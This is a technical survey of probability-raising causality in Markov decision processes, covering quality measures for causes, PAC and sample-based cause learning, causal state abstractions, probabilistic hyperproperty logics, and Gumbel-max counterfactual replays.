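In the two-state example, {c₁} has precision 1 and recall 2/3, while {c₁, c₂} has precision 5/8 and recall 5/6. Adding c₂ raises the coverage ratio from 2 to 5 because the set covers more of the effects, but it lowers the f-score from 0.80 to 0.71 because it also introduces many false alarms.

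The recall, coverage ratio and f-score of a cause in an MDP are their lowest values over all policies for which they are defined. All three can be computed in polynomial time for a given cause. The f-score needs a special method because it is a fraction whose numerator and denominator both depend on the policy. The method restarts the run whenever it ends in anything but a true positive, and counts the false positives and false negatives. If X is the highest expected count before the first true positive, the f-score is 2/(X + 2).

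Recall and coverage ratio always rank causes in the same order, because each can be computed from the other. Finding the best strict cause by either measure takes little computation. The algorithm collects every state that is a cause by itself, then keeps those that a run can reach without first visiting another state in the collection. Baier and colleagues call the result the canonical cause. No strict cause has better recall, since any run that visits some strict cause also visits the canonical one.

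An alarm based on the canonical cause goes off as early as possible, which can be too early. In one example, the canonical cause consists of a state s₁ with precision 3/4 and recall 3/5. A later state, s₂, has the same recall but precision 1, so its f-score is higher (0.75 against 0.67). To find the strict cause with the best f-score in a Markov chain, one can let an imaginary controller decide at each candidate state whether to raise the alarm, and compute its best policy in polynomial time. In an MDP, the MDP's own policy works against this controller, so the problem becomes a two-player game, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known.

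For global causes, even finding one with the best recall is hard. A global cause can include states that don't raise the effect's probability on their own, as long as the set as a whole does. The algorithm must choose which of these states to include, and each one it adds reduces the margin by which the set raises the probability.

### Predictors averaged over policies

If a single policy reaches the effect without ever visiting the cause, the cause's worst-case recall and f-score are both 0, even if the cause predicts the effect well under every other policy. *Formal Quality Measures for Predictors in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Klüppelholz and colleagues, 2025) replaces the worst case with an equally weighted average over all memoryless policies, including randomised ones. It applies this average to any set of states that might predict a failure, not only to causes.

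One example is a network that forwards a message through node A with probability 2/3 or node B with probability 1/3. The engineer knows only that the chance of losing the message is between 1/4 and 1/2 at A, and between 1/2 and 1 at B. Two actions at each node correspond to these extremes, so a randomised policy represents one possible set of true loss rates. Node B predicts a loss better than A, with an average f-score of about 0.60 compared with 0.43, even though it handles only half as many messages.

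The same work introduces the causal volume, which is the fraction of memoryless policies under which the predictor raises the probability of the failure. For B, it is 1, because only one policy fails the test. That policy sets the loss rate to exactly 1/2 at both nodes, so passing through B does not change the probability of failure. This one policy still disqualifies B as a cause under the definition that covers every policy. The algorithm for strict causes finds q = w = 1/2 and rejects B in its last step. The causal volume is a sensible correction here, because one coincidental policy is a poor reason to rule out a faulty node.

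Exact averages and volumes are usually infeasible to compute, but one can estimate them by sampling policies at random and evaluating each in polynomial time. Deciding whether the predictor raises the probability under at least one policy takes polynomial time for the strict condition and is in NP for the global one.

Weighting the policies equally is reasonable when they represent unknown loss rates. It is less suitable for a trained controller, because most of the averaged policies are random ones that no training would produce. For a policy that already exists, the scores in the chain it induces are more informative.

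### The lamp and the crash

Suppose a machine develops a hidden fault in one run out of ten. The fault lights a warning lamp, and half of the faulty runs later end in a crash. Runs without the fault never light the lamp or crash. The probability of a crash is 5% overall and 50% once the lamp is lit. The machine makes no choices, so these probabilities hold under every policy, and the lit lamp is a strict probability-raising cause of the crash. But if someone disconnects the lamp, the probability of a crash is still 5%.

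The quality measures cannot distinguish the lamp from the fault, because the two occur in exactly the same runs and so both have precision 1/2, recall 1 and an f-score of 2/3. Kleinberg and Mishra's filter might distinguish them, because it compares faulty machines whose lamp is lit with faulty machines whose lamp is dark. This requires records of the fault itself and some faulty machines with broken bulbs. Even then, the resulting difference of zero is only one term in an average.

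Baier and colleagues acknowledge in their survey that probabilities alone often give counterintuitive results when events have hidden correlations. A defender of the definition still has two good replies.

One possibility is that the problem lies in the model. If the model has a separate state for the fault, that state is also a strict cause. The canonical cause then consists of the fault alone, because every run passes through the fault before the lamp lights. This is the right answer, but partly by luck, since the canonical cause includes only whichever strict cause comes first. If the fault destroyed the machine by overheating it, the canonical cause would exclude the overheating as well as the lamp.

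A model built from sensor logs may not have a state for the fault. It would then contain a state with the lamp on, which leads to a crash half the time, and a state with the lamp off, which never does. In that model, steering every run to the lamp-off state seems to prevent all crashes.

Adding "disconnect the lamp" to the model as an action does not solve the problem either. A policy that always disconnects the lamp never reaches a state where it is lit, so the definition excludes that policy. Under any other policy, machines with a lit lamp still crash 50% of the time, compared with 5% overall, so the lamp still counts as a cause. The definition compares only runs under the same policy, but showing that the lamp does not cause crashes requires comparing a policy that disconnects it with one that leaves it connected. Both policies lead to a crash in 5% of runs.

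For some purposes, a symptom is as useful as a cause. An operator who wants warning of a crash cannot see the fault that causes it but can see a warning lamp. For this use, the survey describes *p-causes* in Markov chains, which are sets of partial runs after which an error has at least probability p. Almost every run with an error must begin with one of these partial runs. The operator chooses p according to how many false alarms are acceptable. The lit lamp qualifies for any p up to 1/2, so a monitor should use it even though it does not cause the crash.

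A monitor is useful, however, only if someone can act on its warning, and under the definition for MDPs, that ability can stop the warning from counting as a cause. Suppose the operator can switch the machine off when the lamp lights. Some policy then avoids the crash from that state, so w = 0 and the lamp is no longer a cause. A monitor's designer should therefore fix the policy currently in use and look for causes in the chain it induces, where nobody is yet responding to the alarm.

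The strict definition in the full MDP is better for choosing states to avoid. If a state satisfies it, even the safest continuation from that state leaves the effect more likely than it was at the start of the run, so a controller has good reason to avoid the state. Whether avoiding it helps still depends on where the alternative leads. Disconnecting the lamp, for example, leads to a faulty machine with a dark lamp, which also crashes half the time.

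## Finding causes in unknown and very large models

The algorithm of Baier and colleagues decides whether a state c is a strict cause by comparing two probabilities. The first, w, is the lowest probability of the effect from c. The second, q, is the highest overall probability of the effect when every visit to c leads to it with probability w. Computing w and q requires every state and transition probability of the MDP. Engineers often know the transition probabilities only roughly, and a small error can change the result. If w is 0.50 and q is 0.49, overestimating q by 0.02 gives 0.51, and the algorithm misclassifies a cause as a non-cause.

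### Uncertain transition probabilities

Oura and Ito (2025), in *Probability-Raising Causality for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes with PAC Guarantees*, consider models whose structure the engineer knows but whose probabilities depend on uncertain parameters. A robot might drift sideways in 10% to 15% of its moves, for example. The engineer describes the uncertainty by a probability distribution over the parameters, and each draw from it gives an ordinary MDP. A set of states may be a strict cause in some of these MDPs and not in others, so the method estimates how likely it is to be one:

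1. Draw N parameter values, which give N ordinary MDPs.
2. In each MDP, test every state by comparing w and q.
3. For each state, count the samples in which it is a cause, and convert the count into a lower bound on its probability of being one. Drop the state unless this bound exceeds a threshold δ.
4. In each sample, compute the canonical cause from the remaining states, meaning the causes that a run can reach before any other.
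5. Select a few of these canonical causes that together cover all N samples.

A canonical cause C covers another sample if every state in C is also a cause in that sample, and if every path to the effect through the sample's own canonical cause also passes through C. In one example with 1,000 samples, the canonical cause was {s₂, s₃} in 991 samples, {s₃} in seven and {s₁, s₃} in two. Every path to the effect through s₁ or s₂ also passes through s₃, so {s₃} covers all 1,000 samples and is the only cause the method returns.

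The result has three properties, each with a confidence β that the engineer chooses:

- Every selected set is a strict cause with probability greater than δ.
- The selection is exhaustive. It maximises a lower bound on the probability that one of its sets has the best recall, which means that it precedes the largest possible share of failures.
- The selection has no redundant members. Removing any set makes it less likely to include a cause with the best recall.

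The bounds come from counting how many samples pass the test. A set that is a cause with probability t passes in all N samples with probability tᴺ. If it passes every time, the lower bound is (1 − β)^(1/N), which for 99% confidence is 0.955 after 100 samples and 0.995 after 1,000. Each failed test lowers the bound. The formula does not depend on the number of states or parameters, but the guarantee holds only for the assumed distribution, so it does not cover the real robot if its drift rate lies outside the assumed range.

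Oura and Ito tested the method on a 10 × 10 grid with three obstacles, where a robot can enter forbidden cells from above or below. At one cell on the lower approach, it enters a forbidden cell with a probability between 0.45 and 0.6, whatever action it takes. At a similar cell on the upper approach, the probability is between 0.5 and 0.7. The causes lie on whichever approach is more dangerous. Since both probabilities are uniformly distributed, this is the upper approach in five sixths of the models.

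With 100 samples and δ = 0.001, the method found one set of causes on the upper approach and two on the lower. Checking a single model with average parameters found only the upper set. Checking the eight models at the extremes of the parameter ranges found all three sets but did not show how likely each was to be a cause. The lower bounds stayed below the estimated true probabilities at every sample size and approached them as the number of samples increased.

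When Oura and Ito raised δ to 0.1, their method kept only the upper set, although the lower approach is more dangerous in a sixth of the models. The threshold applies to the lower bound on the probability, and about 17 samples out of 100 are too few to put that bound above 0.1. An engineer looking for rare causes therefore needs a low threshold or many more samples.

In a second version of the grid, the robot could also go back down an aisle that had been one-way, and fewer cells were causes. This fits the definition, because a cell is not a cause if the robot can still turn back from it by following a careful policy.

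### Causes learned from sampled transitions

Sometimes we have no distribution over models, only a system that returns one next state per trial. Oura, Fainekos and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Probabilistic Causes for Reachability in Markov Decision Processes*, point out two reasons why the usual check suits this setting badly. The check builds w into the changed MDP, but w is unknown, so an error in its estimate carries over to q. The check also compares a conditional probability with an unconditional one, and these can be very close.

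Suppose that, under some fixed policy, 99% of runs visit c. The effect occurs in 50% of those runs and in 10% of the others, so its overall probability is 49.6%. Detecting that 50% is higher than 49.6% requires estimating both to within about 0.2 percentage points, which takes around 240,000 runs at 95% confidence. A few thousand runs are enough to detect the 40-point difference between runs that visit c and runs that don't.

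Oura and colleagues instead modify the MDP by adding restarts. This reduces the check to two queries about conditional reachability, which is the probability that a run reaches one set of states given that it reaches another. The modification needs no reachability probabilities from the original MDP.

*Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families* (2026) describes the general restart method for such queries. Whenever a run can no longer meet the condition, the modified model sends it back to the initial state. For example, let a run visit c with probability 0.2, and let the effect follow with probability 0.7 after c. Every run that misses c starts again, so the probability x of eventually reaching the effect satisfies

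x = 0.2 · 0.7 + 0.8 · x

and the solution is x = 0.7, the conditional probability. Restarting discards the runs that miss c, just as conditioning does, but what remains is an ordinary reachability problem.

However, restarts create loops, even in a model that had none, and loops slow down value iteration. In the example, the gap between the lower and upper bounds is multiplied by 0.8 each round. If only one run in a thousand visited c, the factor would be 0.999, and narrowing the gap to 0.01 would take about 4,600 rounds.

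The learning algorithm of Oura and colleagues alternates between sampling and checking. It uses value iteration from below and above to bound the probabilities. It labels a state "causal" once the bounds prove that the state raises the probability of the effect, "non-causal" once they prove that it does not, and "undecided" until then. For example, if one probability lies between 0.55 and 0.65 and the other between 0.30 and 0.50, the first is larger, but if the second range is 0.40 to 0.60, the ranges overlap and either could be larger. The engineer can stop the algorithm at any time and use the labels assigned so far.

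Oura and colleagues prove that the reduction is correct and derive bounds on how many samples are needed. No such bound can depend on the size of the model alone, because samples can miss a rare exit from a state. Akshay and colleagues found the same problem when certifying that a policy reaches its target. If a run can leave c only by a rare exit to the effect, w is 1, but samples that miss this exit give an estimate of 0, which would rule out c as a cause.

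Near-ties also take many samples to settle, and sampling cannot settle exact ties. Node B in the message network had w = q = 1/2, so an arbitrarily small change in the loss rates would alter the verdict. No finite sample can rule out such a change, so a method that relies on bounds has to leave the node undecided.

Oura and colleagues report that their method identified causes quickly and reliably in experiments on two benchmarks. But the method still has to explore the state space, and for many systems the number of states is the harder problem.

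### Merging states that share the same causes

*Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) uses causes to make the model smaller. Its running example is an electric taxi that has to deliver a passenger without running out of battery. Each move uses charge, whether it succeeds (with probability 0.9) or leaves the taxi stuck in traffic. A charging station in one corner refills the battery. Four variables describe a state: two coordinates, the battery level from 0 to 5, and whether the passenger is on board. The model has 93 states on a 3 × 3 grid, about 8,200 on a 10 × 10 grid, and about ten million on a 100 × 100 grid.

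Many of these states differ in ways that have no bearing on the battery. To find out which differences matter, Schmidt and colleagues adapt feature causality, a notion that researchers first developed for configurable software. They describe each state by yes-or-no conditions such as "battery ≥ 3" or "x ≥ 2". The effect is now a set of states, for instance those with a low risk of running out of battery. A cause of this effect is a set of conditions that meets two requirements:

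- At least one state under consideration satisfies the conditions, and every such state belongs to the effect.
- Dropping any of the conditions would let in a state outside the effect.

For the taxi, one such cause is "battery ≥ 1, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 2", which describes a taxi at the charging station with some charge left. None of the causes involves the passenger.

Unlike a cause that raises the probability of an effect, this kind of cause explains why a state has the value it has, without referring to an earlier event in a run. It doesn't solve the problem of the warning lamp. If the lamp lights only in faulty machines, then "lamp on" is a minimal sufficient condition for a running machine to have a high risk of crashing, and so counts as a cause. However, Schmidt and colleagues look for a small collection of causes that explains the whole effect. This would favour "fault present", because it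 also covers faulty machines whose lamp has not lit yet.

The method turns causes into a smaller model as follows:

1. Compute the value of every state, such as the lowest probability of running out of battery that any policy can achieve from it.
2. Choose the effect by a threshold on these values, for example 10% above or below the value of the initial state.
3. Find a small collection of causes that covers the effect.
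4. Group together the states that satisfy exactly the same causes.
5. Build a model with one state per group.

An iterative version repeats the search on successive slices of the state space and produces finer groups. A simpler alternative, common in earlier work, only deletes variables that appear in no cause. It never gives fewer groups than the five steps above, and on 38% of the benchmarks it deleted nothing.

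The last step has to reconcile grouped states that behave differently. For example, a group may contain states q and r, where an action leads to state s with probability 0.1 from q and 0 from r. Schmidt and colleagues compare three ways of merging such states.

| Merged model | Probability of moving from the group to s | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.05 | none |
| Interval MDP, which gives only bounds on each probability | between 0 and 0.1 | true value lies between the worst and best case |
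| Game against an opponent | 0.1 or 0, as the opponent chooses between q and r | true value lies between the worst and best case |

Averaging over merged states can underestimate or overestimate the best policy's probability of reaching the target. In a small MDP where that probability is 0.6, merging two states lowers the estimate to 0.5, and merging a third with them raises it to 1. The guarantees for the interval MDP and the game concern the best possible policy. They provide a benchmark for a learned policy but do not verify it, because a neural network may choose different actions in states that the abstraction has merged.

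Schmidt and colleagues ran the method on standard verification benchmarks, starting with versions of around 10,000 states. The one-shot grouping kept less than 20% of the states on 13 of 14 benchmarks. The smaller models were not always useful, though, since even the iterative grouping, which did best on quality, gave tight bounds on 10 of the 14 benchmarks and good policies on only five. To measure a policy's quality, Schmidt and colleagues applied it to the original MDP and scaled the loss from 0 (optimal) to 1 (worst possible).

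The game generally gave the tightest bounds, often with no gap between them, whereas the interval MDP gave only the trivial bounds 0 and 1 on about half of the benchmarks. Averaging produced nearly optimal policies in almost half of the experiments, although it has no guarantee. Merging worked best when whole variables, or large parts of their range, were irrelevant to the property. It failed on artificial models where a single state decides the outcome, because the abstraction could then shrink to two states.

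The method's first step solves the full model, so by the time it has found the causes, it has already computed the answer that the smaller model is supposed to provide. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and present the work as a step towards scalability. Finding the causes also takes a lot of computation, and some searches on models of around 100,000 states had not finished after 12 hours.

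They therefore also took causes from small versions of a model and used them to group the states of larger versions, which had up to about a million states. The number of groups was again less than 20% of the number of states, even where the abstraction of the small version had kept more than 60%. The policies often got worse, in some cases as bad as possible, but on several of the large models the loss was close to 0. The bounds from the interval MDP or the game hold for any grouping of states, so they remain valid with borrowed causes, but they can become too wide to be useful. Building the merged model still requires the transitions of every state in the large model, but not the states' values.

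## Comparing policies inside one formula

Like the question of whether the warning lamp causes crashes, many questions about actions call for a comparison of two policies. Suppose a car is driving behind a truck. Another car is approaching in the opposite lane with probability 0.2; otherwise the road is clear. The driver sees which is the case, then stays behind the truck or overtakes, and the run ends in a crash or a safe arrival. The probability of a crash is:

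| | Stay | Overtake |
|---|---|---|
| Car approaching | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Road clear | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Suppose we want to know whether overtaking when a car is approaching makes a crash more likely. A model checker can compute that the minimum crash probability, Pmin, is 0.01, for a driver who always stays, and that the maximum, Pmax, is 0.076, for one who always overtakes. The difference shows that the policy affects the crash probability, but it combines the effect of overtaking into oncoming traffic with that of overtaking on a clear road.

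PCTL* cannot compare policies inside one formula, because its P operator compares a probability only with a constant and it has no names for policies. Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues (2020) illustrate the consequences in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* with a formula of the form "P<0.5 [ φ ] or P>0.5 [ φ ]". In an MDP, each bound must hold under all policies, so the formula is true only if every policy gives φ a probability below 0.5 or every policy gives it a probability above 0.5. This is a stronger condition than "no policy gives φ a probability of exactly 0.5", which is how one might read the formula.

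### Formulas with names for policies

A hyperproperty relates several runs of a system. Many come from computer security, where a typical requirement is that two runs with different secrets look the same to an outsider. Probabilistic hyperproperties compare probabilities, and in 2020 two groups independently extended them to MDPs by letting formulas quantify over policies.

Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah (2020), in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes*, introduced PHL (Probabilistic Hyper Logic). A PHL formula can name policies σ₁ and σ₂, name paths π₁ and π₂ that these policies produce, and compare weighted sums of probabilities. One of their examples is the question about overtaking. Let p mean "a car is approaching", b "the driver overtakes" and e "crash". With X for "at the next step", the formula is

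∃σ₁ ∃σ₂. ( ∀π₁:σ₁ ∀π₂:σ₂. G ¬(p[π₁] ∧ X b[π₁]) ∧ ψ ) ∧ P(F e[σ₁]) < P(F e[σ₂])

It is true if there are two deterministic policies that meet three conditions:

- σ₁ never overtakes when a car is approaching.
- σ₁ and σ₂ choose the same actions, except that σ₂ may overtake when a car is approaching. This is the part written ψ, which applies to each pair of paths until their state labels first differ.
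- A crash is more likely under σ₂ than under σ₁.

Let σ₁ always stay, and let σ₂ overtake only when a car is approaching. The probability of a crash is 0.01 under σ₁ and 0.2 · 0.30 + 0.8 · 0.01 = 0.068 under σ₂, so the formula is true. Without ψ, the formula would also be true for a σ₂ that overtakes only on a clear road. That policy's crash probability is 0.018, which is higher than 0.01 for a reason unrelated to oncoming traffic.

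The formula expresses a weak notion of cause because it requires only one suitable pair of policies. Suppose the model is modified so that overtaking first brings the car into the opposite lane, where the driver can either carry on, with a crash probability of 0.30, or pull back at once, with a crash probability of 0.005. Once the cars are in different lanes, ψ no longer restricts σ₂. The formula is still true because σ₂ may carry on, even though a driver who overtakes and pulls back is slightly safer than one who stays (0.009 against 0.01). A stricter version requires σ₂ to be at least as dangerous as σ₁ for every pair that meets the first two conditions. This version holds in the original model but fails in the modified one.

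Ábrahám and colleagues extended HyperPCTL, an earlier logic for Markov chains, so that its formulas quantify first over policies and then over the states where runs begin. A formula can therefore compare runs of the same policy from two states, for instance to check that a program's running time does not depend on a secret key. HyperPCTL also allows nested probability operators, which PHL does not.

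### Why no algorithm can check every formula

Both groups proved that model checking is undecidable for their logics. The proofs use probabilistic Büchi automata, which read an infinite sequence of letters and change state at random after each one. The automaton accepts a sequence if it has a positive probability of visiting an accepting state infinitely often. No algorithm can decide for every such automaton whether it accepts at least one sequence.

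One can turn the automaton into an MDP where the policy chooses the next letter. Ordinary model checking can handle this MDP because the policy can choose each letter based on the automaton's current state. A hyperproperty can also require all paths under the policy to carry the same letters. The policy then has to fix its sequence of letters in advance, whatever state the automaton reaches, and finding such a policy is the undecidable problem. The difficulty comes from formulas that can prevent a policy from using what it observes.

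The problem becomes decidable if policies must be deterministic and have at most a fixed number of memory states, since there are then finitely many of them. For deterministic policies without memory, Ábrahám and colleagues show that checking a HyperPCTL formula with a single "there is a policy" quantifier is NP-complete. Trying every policy is rarely practical. An MDP with 20 states and two actions in each has about a million such policies and about a trillion pairs of them.

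Most learned policies are memoryless, but considering only memoryless policies can change whether a formula holds. Suppose one action leads to a target and the other leaves the system where it is. A memoryless policy eventually reaches the target with probability 1 if it gives the first action any positive probability, and with probability 0 otherwise. A policy with memory can reach the target with probability 0.5 by tossing a fair coin at the first step and sticking with the result.

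### Proving, refuting and searching

For policies with unlimited memory, Dimitrova and colleagues give one procedure that can prove a formula about all policies and another that can refute it. Both run two or more copies of the MDP side by side, a construction called self-composition.

The proving procedure adds an automaton that blocks any step violating the condition on paths. It then lets a single joint policy control all the copies and uses linear programming to compute the highest value such a policy can achieve. Separate policies are a special case of a joint policy, so if this value is within the bound, the formula is true. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

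This happens with the stricter overtaking formula. In a fifth of the cases where the first copy has a clear road, the second has a car approaching. The labels already differ in these cases, so the joint policy is allowed to overtake in the first copy and stay in the second. Doing so raises the first copy's crash probability to 0.0116, while the second copy's remains 0.01. The procedure therefore cannot confirm the formula. The formula is still true, because a real driver's decision cannot depend on the traffic in another copy of the world.

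The refuting procedure searches for a counterexample among deterministic policies with bounded memory. A synthesis tool proposes policies that satisfy the condition on paths, and the model checker PRISM computes the resulting probabilities. If these do not violate the formula, the procedure excludes the candidate and tries another. Dimitrova and colleagues tested the procedure on robots that share a grid, asking whether the other robots' plans can change one robot's chance of reaching its goal by more than 0.25. The plans can change it by that much, and with two robots and 625 states the procedure found a counterexample in about three minutes. With three robots and only 36 states it took more than nine minutes, most of it spent synthesising the ninth and last candidate.

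Ábrahám and colleagues instead translate the whole problem for an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. They consider only memoryless, deterministic policies. The encoding works as follows:

1. For each state, a variable represents the action the policy chooses there.
2. For each combination of states in the self-composition, further variables represent the truth of each part of the formula and the value of each probability.
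3. Constraints link every probability to the probabilities at the next states, given the chosen actions. These are the same equations that a model checker solves for a fixed policy.
4. For "until" formulas, an extra variable must decrease along some path to the target wherever the probability is positive. Without it, a loop that never reaches the target would satisfy the equations with any value.

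If the constraints have a solution, that solution contains the policy. For a formula about all policies, the solver looks for a counterexample. The method was slow even on small models. Checking whether a program leaks a three-bit key took 43 minutes on a model with 112 states. Finding a way to simulate a die with coin tosses took almost 17 hours on a model with 20 states and 404 transitions.

*Deductive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (2023) describes a faster search that discards whole sets of policies when it can show that all of them violate the formula. This search considerably outperformed HyperProb, the tool based on the SMT encoding.

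### A fragment that scales

Many useful formulas only compare the probabilities of reaching certain states and place no condition on pairs of paths. *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability* (Gerlach, Winkler et al., 2025) gives an algorithm for formulas that compare a weighted sum of such probabilities with a constant. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler et al., 2026) extends it to conjunctions of comparisons and to states that a run visits infinitely often. Once the policies are fixed, each probability can be computed on the original MDP, so self-composition is unnecessary.

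For a single comparison, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Group the probabilities that share both a policy and an initial state. A policy with memory can remember where it started, so each group can be optimised separately.
2. Extend the states with a record of the targets already visited, and give a reward on the first visit to each target, equal to its weight in the sum.
3. Compute the highest and lowest expected total reward for each group.
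4. Add up the results. Policies can attain every value between the two totals by choosing at random between the best and the worst policy at the start.

One example is a method for getting a fair result from a biased coin. One tosses the coin twice, takes the first toss if the two differ, and otherwise starts again. Suppose a policy can set the probability of heads for each toss anywhere between 0.59 and 0.61, and the reward is 1 for heads-tails and −1 for tails-heads. The highest expected reward comes from using 0.61 for the first toss and 0.59 for the second. A round then gives heads-tails with probability 0.2501 and tails-heads with probability 0.2301. Dividing the difference by 0.4802, the probability that the two tosses differ, gives an expected reward of about 0.042. The lowest expected reward is about −0.042, so under every policy the probabilities of the two results differ by less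 than 0.05.

The problem for a single comparison is PSPACE-hard and solvable in exponential time when the number of targets is unlimited. It takes polynomial time if any one of three conditions holds: the number of different target sets is bounded, runs cannot leave a target once they reach it, or each probability has its own policy. The same conditions make conjunctions tractable, except that under either of the first two, requiring two values to differ by more than some margin can make the problem NP-complete.

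If policies must be memoryless and deterministic, even deciding whether some policy reaches two targets with equal probability is NP-complete. This restriction makes the problem harder because these policies achieve only isolated values, and randomising is no longer allowed to produce the values in between. Gerlach and colleagues prove the hardness by building an MDP from a graph, where each move between vertices halves the probability of success. A policy then achieves the required value only if it follows a route that visits every vertex exactly once, and finding such a route is a well-known NP-hard problem.

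The table compares their 2026 implementation with HyperProb and with HyperPAYNT, the tool that discards sets of policies. The time limit was one hour.

| Question | States | Gerlach and colleagues | HyperPAYNT | HyperProb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the running time leak a key? (small) | 423 | under 1 s | under 1 s | 3,055 s |
| Does the running time leak a key? (large) | 307,175 | 25 s | timeout | out of memory |
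| Is a target at least as likely from one state as from another? | 25 | under 1 s | 2,487 s | timeout |
| Is the coin method exactly fair? (200 tosses per round) | 39,803 | 11 s | timeout | timeout |
| Can a janitor affect a robot's chance of reaching its goal? | 994,803 | 7 s | timeout | not supported |

The other two tools are limited to memoryless, deterministic policies, so in some rows they address a different problem. The model in the third row belongs to a set of seven small models. In four of them, including this one, every memoryless, deterministic policy satisfies the formula, but some policy with memory or randomisation violates it.

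The overtaking formula is outside the fragment because ψ links the actions of two policies along their paths. For a policy that already exists, an engineer can do a simpler check by forcing the network to stay or to overtake when a car is approaching, keeping its choices everywhere else, and model-checking the two induced Markov chains. The quantifiers are needed only when the claim must hold for policies nobody has trained yet.

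### Each copy has its own luck

These formulas express interventions. Like the interventional operators of PCFTL, they compare what would follow from a given state under different policies. Suppose a driver overtook with a car approaching, and crashed. For a new attempt from the state "car approaching", a formula can compare the crash probability of overtaking, 0.30, with that of staying, 0.01.

In a self-composition, the copies draw their random outcomes independently. Neither logic can require a chance event from the recorded run, such as the other driver braking late, to happen again under a different policy, unless the model records that event in its state. A formula can then start from a state where the event has already happened.

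## Reconstructing what would have happened on an observed run

The robot on the grid tried to go south and slipped onto the hazard. The two equations for "east" showed that the transition probabilities alone do not determine whether it would have avoided the hazard by going east.

Oberst and Sontag proposed the Gumbel-max model in 2019 as a general rule for choosing the equation. It works for any MDP with finitely many states and gives a definite probability for every alternative outcome. Those probabilities depend on an assumption about how the same randomness would have affected the outcome of a different action.

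### One noise value for each possible next state

The model draws a separate noise value for every state at every time step. The next state is the one with the highest score:

Sₜ₊₁ = argmaxₛ [ log δ(Sₜ, Aₜ)(s) + Gₜ(s) ]

Here δ(Sₜ, Aₜ)(s) is the MDP's probability of moving to s, and "argmax" means the state s for which the expression in brackets is largest. The values Gₜ(s) are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, each computed as −log(−log u) from a new number u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A state that the action cannot reach never comes next, because its probability is 0 and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity.

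The current state and action affect the scores only through the transition probabilities. The noise Gₜ(s) is indexed only by the destination s and the time t, so it stays the same whatever the robot does at time t, and a replay can reuse it.

The equation must also reproduce the MDP's own probabilities. To see that it does, write W(s) for −log u, which is an exponentially distributed waiting time with rate 1. Then G(s) = −log W(s), and the score of s is

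log p(s) − log W(s) = −log( W(s) / p(s) )

where p(s) is short for the transition probability. The highest score belongs to the state with the smallest value of W(s)/p(s), and this value is a waiting time with rate p(s). The probability that s has the shortest waiting time is

∫ p(s) · e^(−p(s)x) · ∏ e^(−p(r)x) dx = p(s) · ∫ e^(−x) dx = p(s)

The product covers all the other states r, whose waiting times must exceed x. The exponents add up to −x because the probabilities add up to 1. Each state therefore comes next with its probability in the MDP. Since the noise is independent from step to step, whole paths also have the same probabilities as in the MDP.

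### Counterfactual stability

A simpler equation would also reproduce the probabilities. One can put the states in some order, divide the interval from 0 to 1 into one piece per state, each as long as that state's probability, and choose the state whose piece contains a uniform random number U. The earlier equations for "south" and "east" worked this way. But the order is arbitrary, and the replay depends on it.

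Oberst and Sontag illustrate this with four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability under the alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Suppose outcome 2 occurred. If the outcomes are ordered 1, 2, 3, 4, U must lie between 0.25 and 0.5, and under the alternative action that range corresponds to outcome 3. If they are ordered 1, 2, 4, 3, it corresponds to outcome 4. The answer therefore depends on an arbitrary ordering. The first answer is also odd because the replay replaces outcome 2 with outcome 3, even though the alternative action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged.

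Counterfactual stability rules out such replays. Let p(i) be the probability of outcome i under the action taken and p′(i) its probability under the alternative. An SCM is counterfactually stable if, whenever outcome i has occurred, the following holds for every other outcome j:

if p′(i)/p(i) ≥ p′(j)/p(j), then j has probability 0 in the replay.

The outcome can change from i to j only if the alternative action multiplies j's probability by a larger factor than i's. If no outcome j meets this condition, the replay gives i with probability 1.

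The Gumbel-max model has this property because the replay keeps the noise. Suppose the outcome was i, but would have been j under the alternative action. Then

log p(i) + G(i) > log p(j) + G(j)
log p′(j) + G(j) > log p′(i) + G(i)

Adding the two inequalities cancels the noise and leaves p′(j)/p(j) > p′(i)/p(i), which is the condition that stability requires.

In the example with four outcomes, the ratios for outcomes 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 0.83 and 2.5. Stability excludes outcome 3 but allows both 2 and 4. The Gumbel-max model gives outcomes 2 and 4 probabilities of 0.77 and 0.23, whereas each ordering gave a single outcome with certainty.

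When there are only two outcomes, stability implies an older assumption called monotonicity. If a drug raises the survival rate, monotonicity means that the drug never kills a patient who would have survived without it. This is plausible for many treatments, but false for a drug that saves most patients and causes a fatal allergic reaction in a few. A trial that measures only the survival rates with and without the drug cannot distinguish these two cases. Oberst and Sontag therefore describe such assumptions as plausible but untestable.

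With three or more outcomes, stability no longer determines the answer. Oberst and Sontag knew of no other stable model that could represent every distribution, and left open whether one exists. Later work found others, as *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) reports. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) proposes training the mechanism, for example to reduce the variance of the estimated effects. Assuming the Gumbel-max model is therefore a stronger assumption than assuming only stability.

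### Inferring the noise from the run

A run reveals which state had the highest score at each step, but many combinations of noise values are compatible with that. The first stage of Pearl's procedure therefore yields a probability distribution over the noise, and Oberst and Sontag sample from it by rejection:

1. Draw a Gumbel value for every state.
2. Compute the next state from the observed state and action.
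3. Keep the draw if the result is the next state that the run actually reached. Otherwise, discard it and start again.

To replay the step, one adds the retained noise values to the log-probabilities of the possible next states, given the new state and action, and selects the next state with the largest sum. The proportion of draws that lead to a particular next state estimates its probability in the replay.

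Reproducing an observed transition with probability p takes 1/p attempts on average. Given the observed states and actions, the noise at each step is independent of the noise at every other step, so one can sample the noise for each step separately. A run of 20 steps, each with probability 0.1, then takes about 200 attempts, whereas reproducing the whole run at once would take about 10²⁰.

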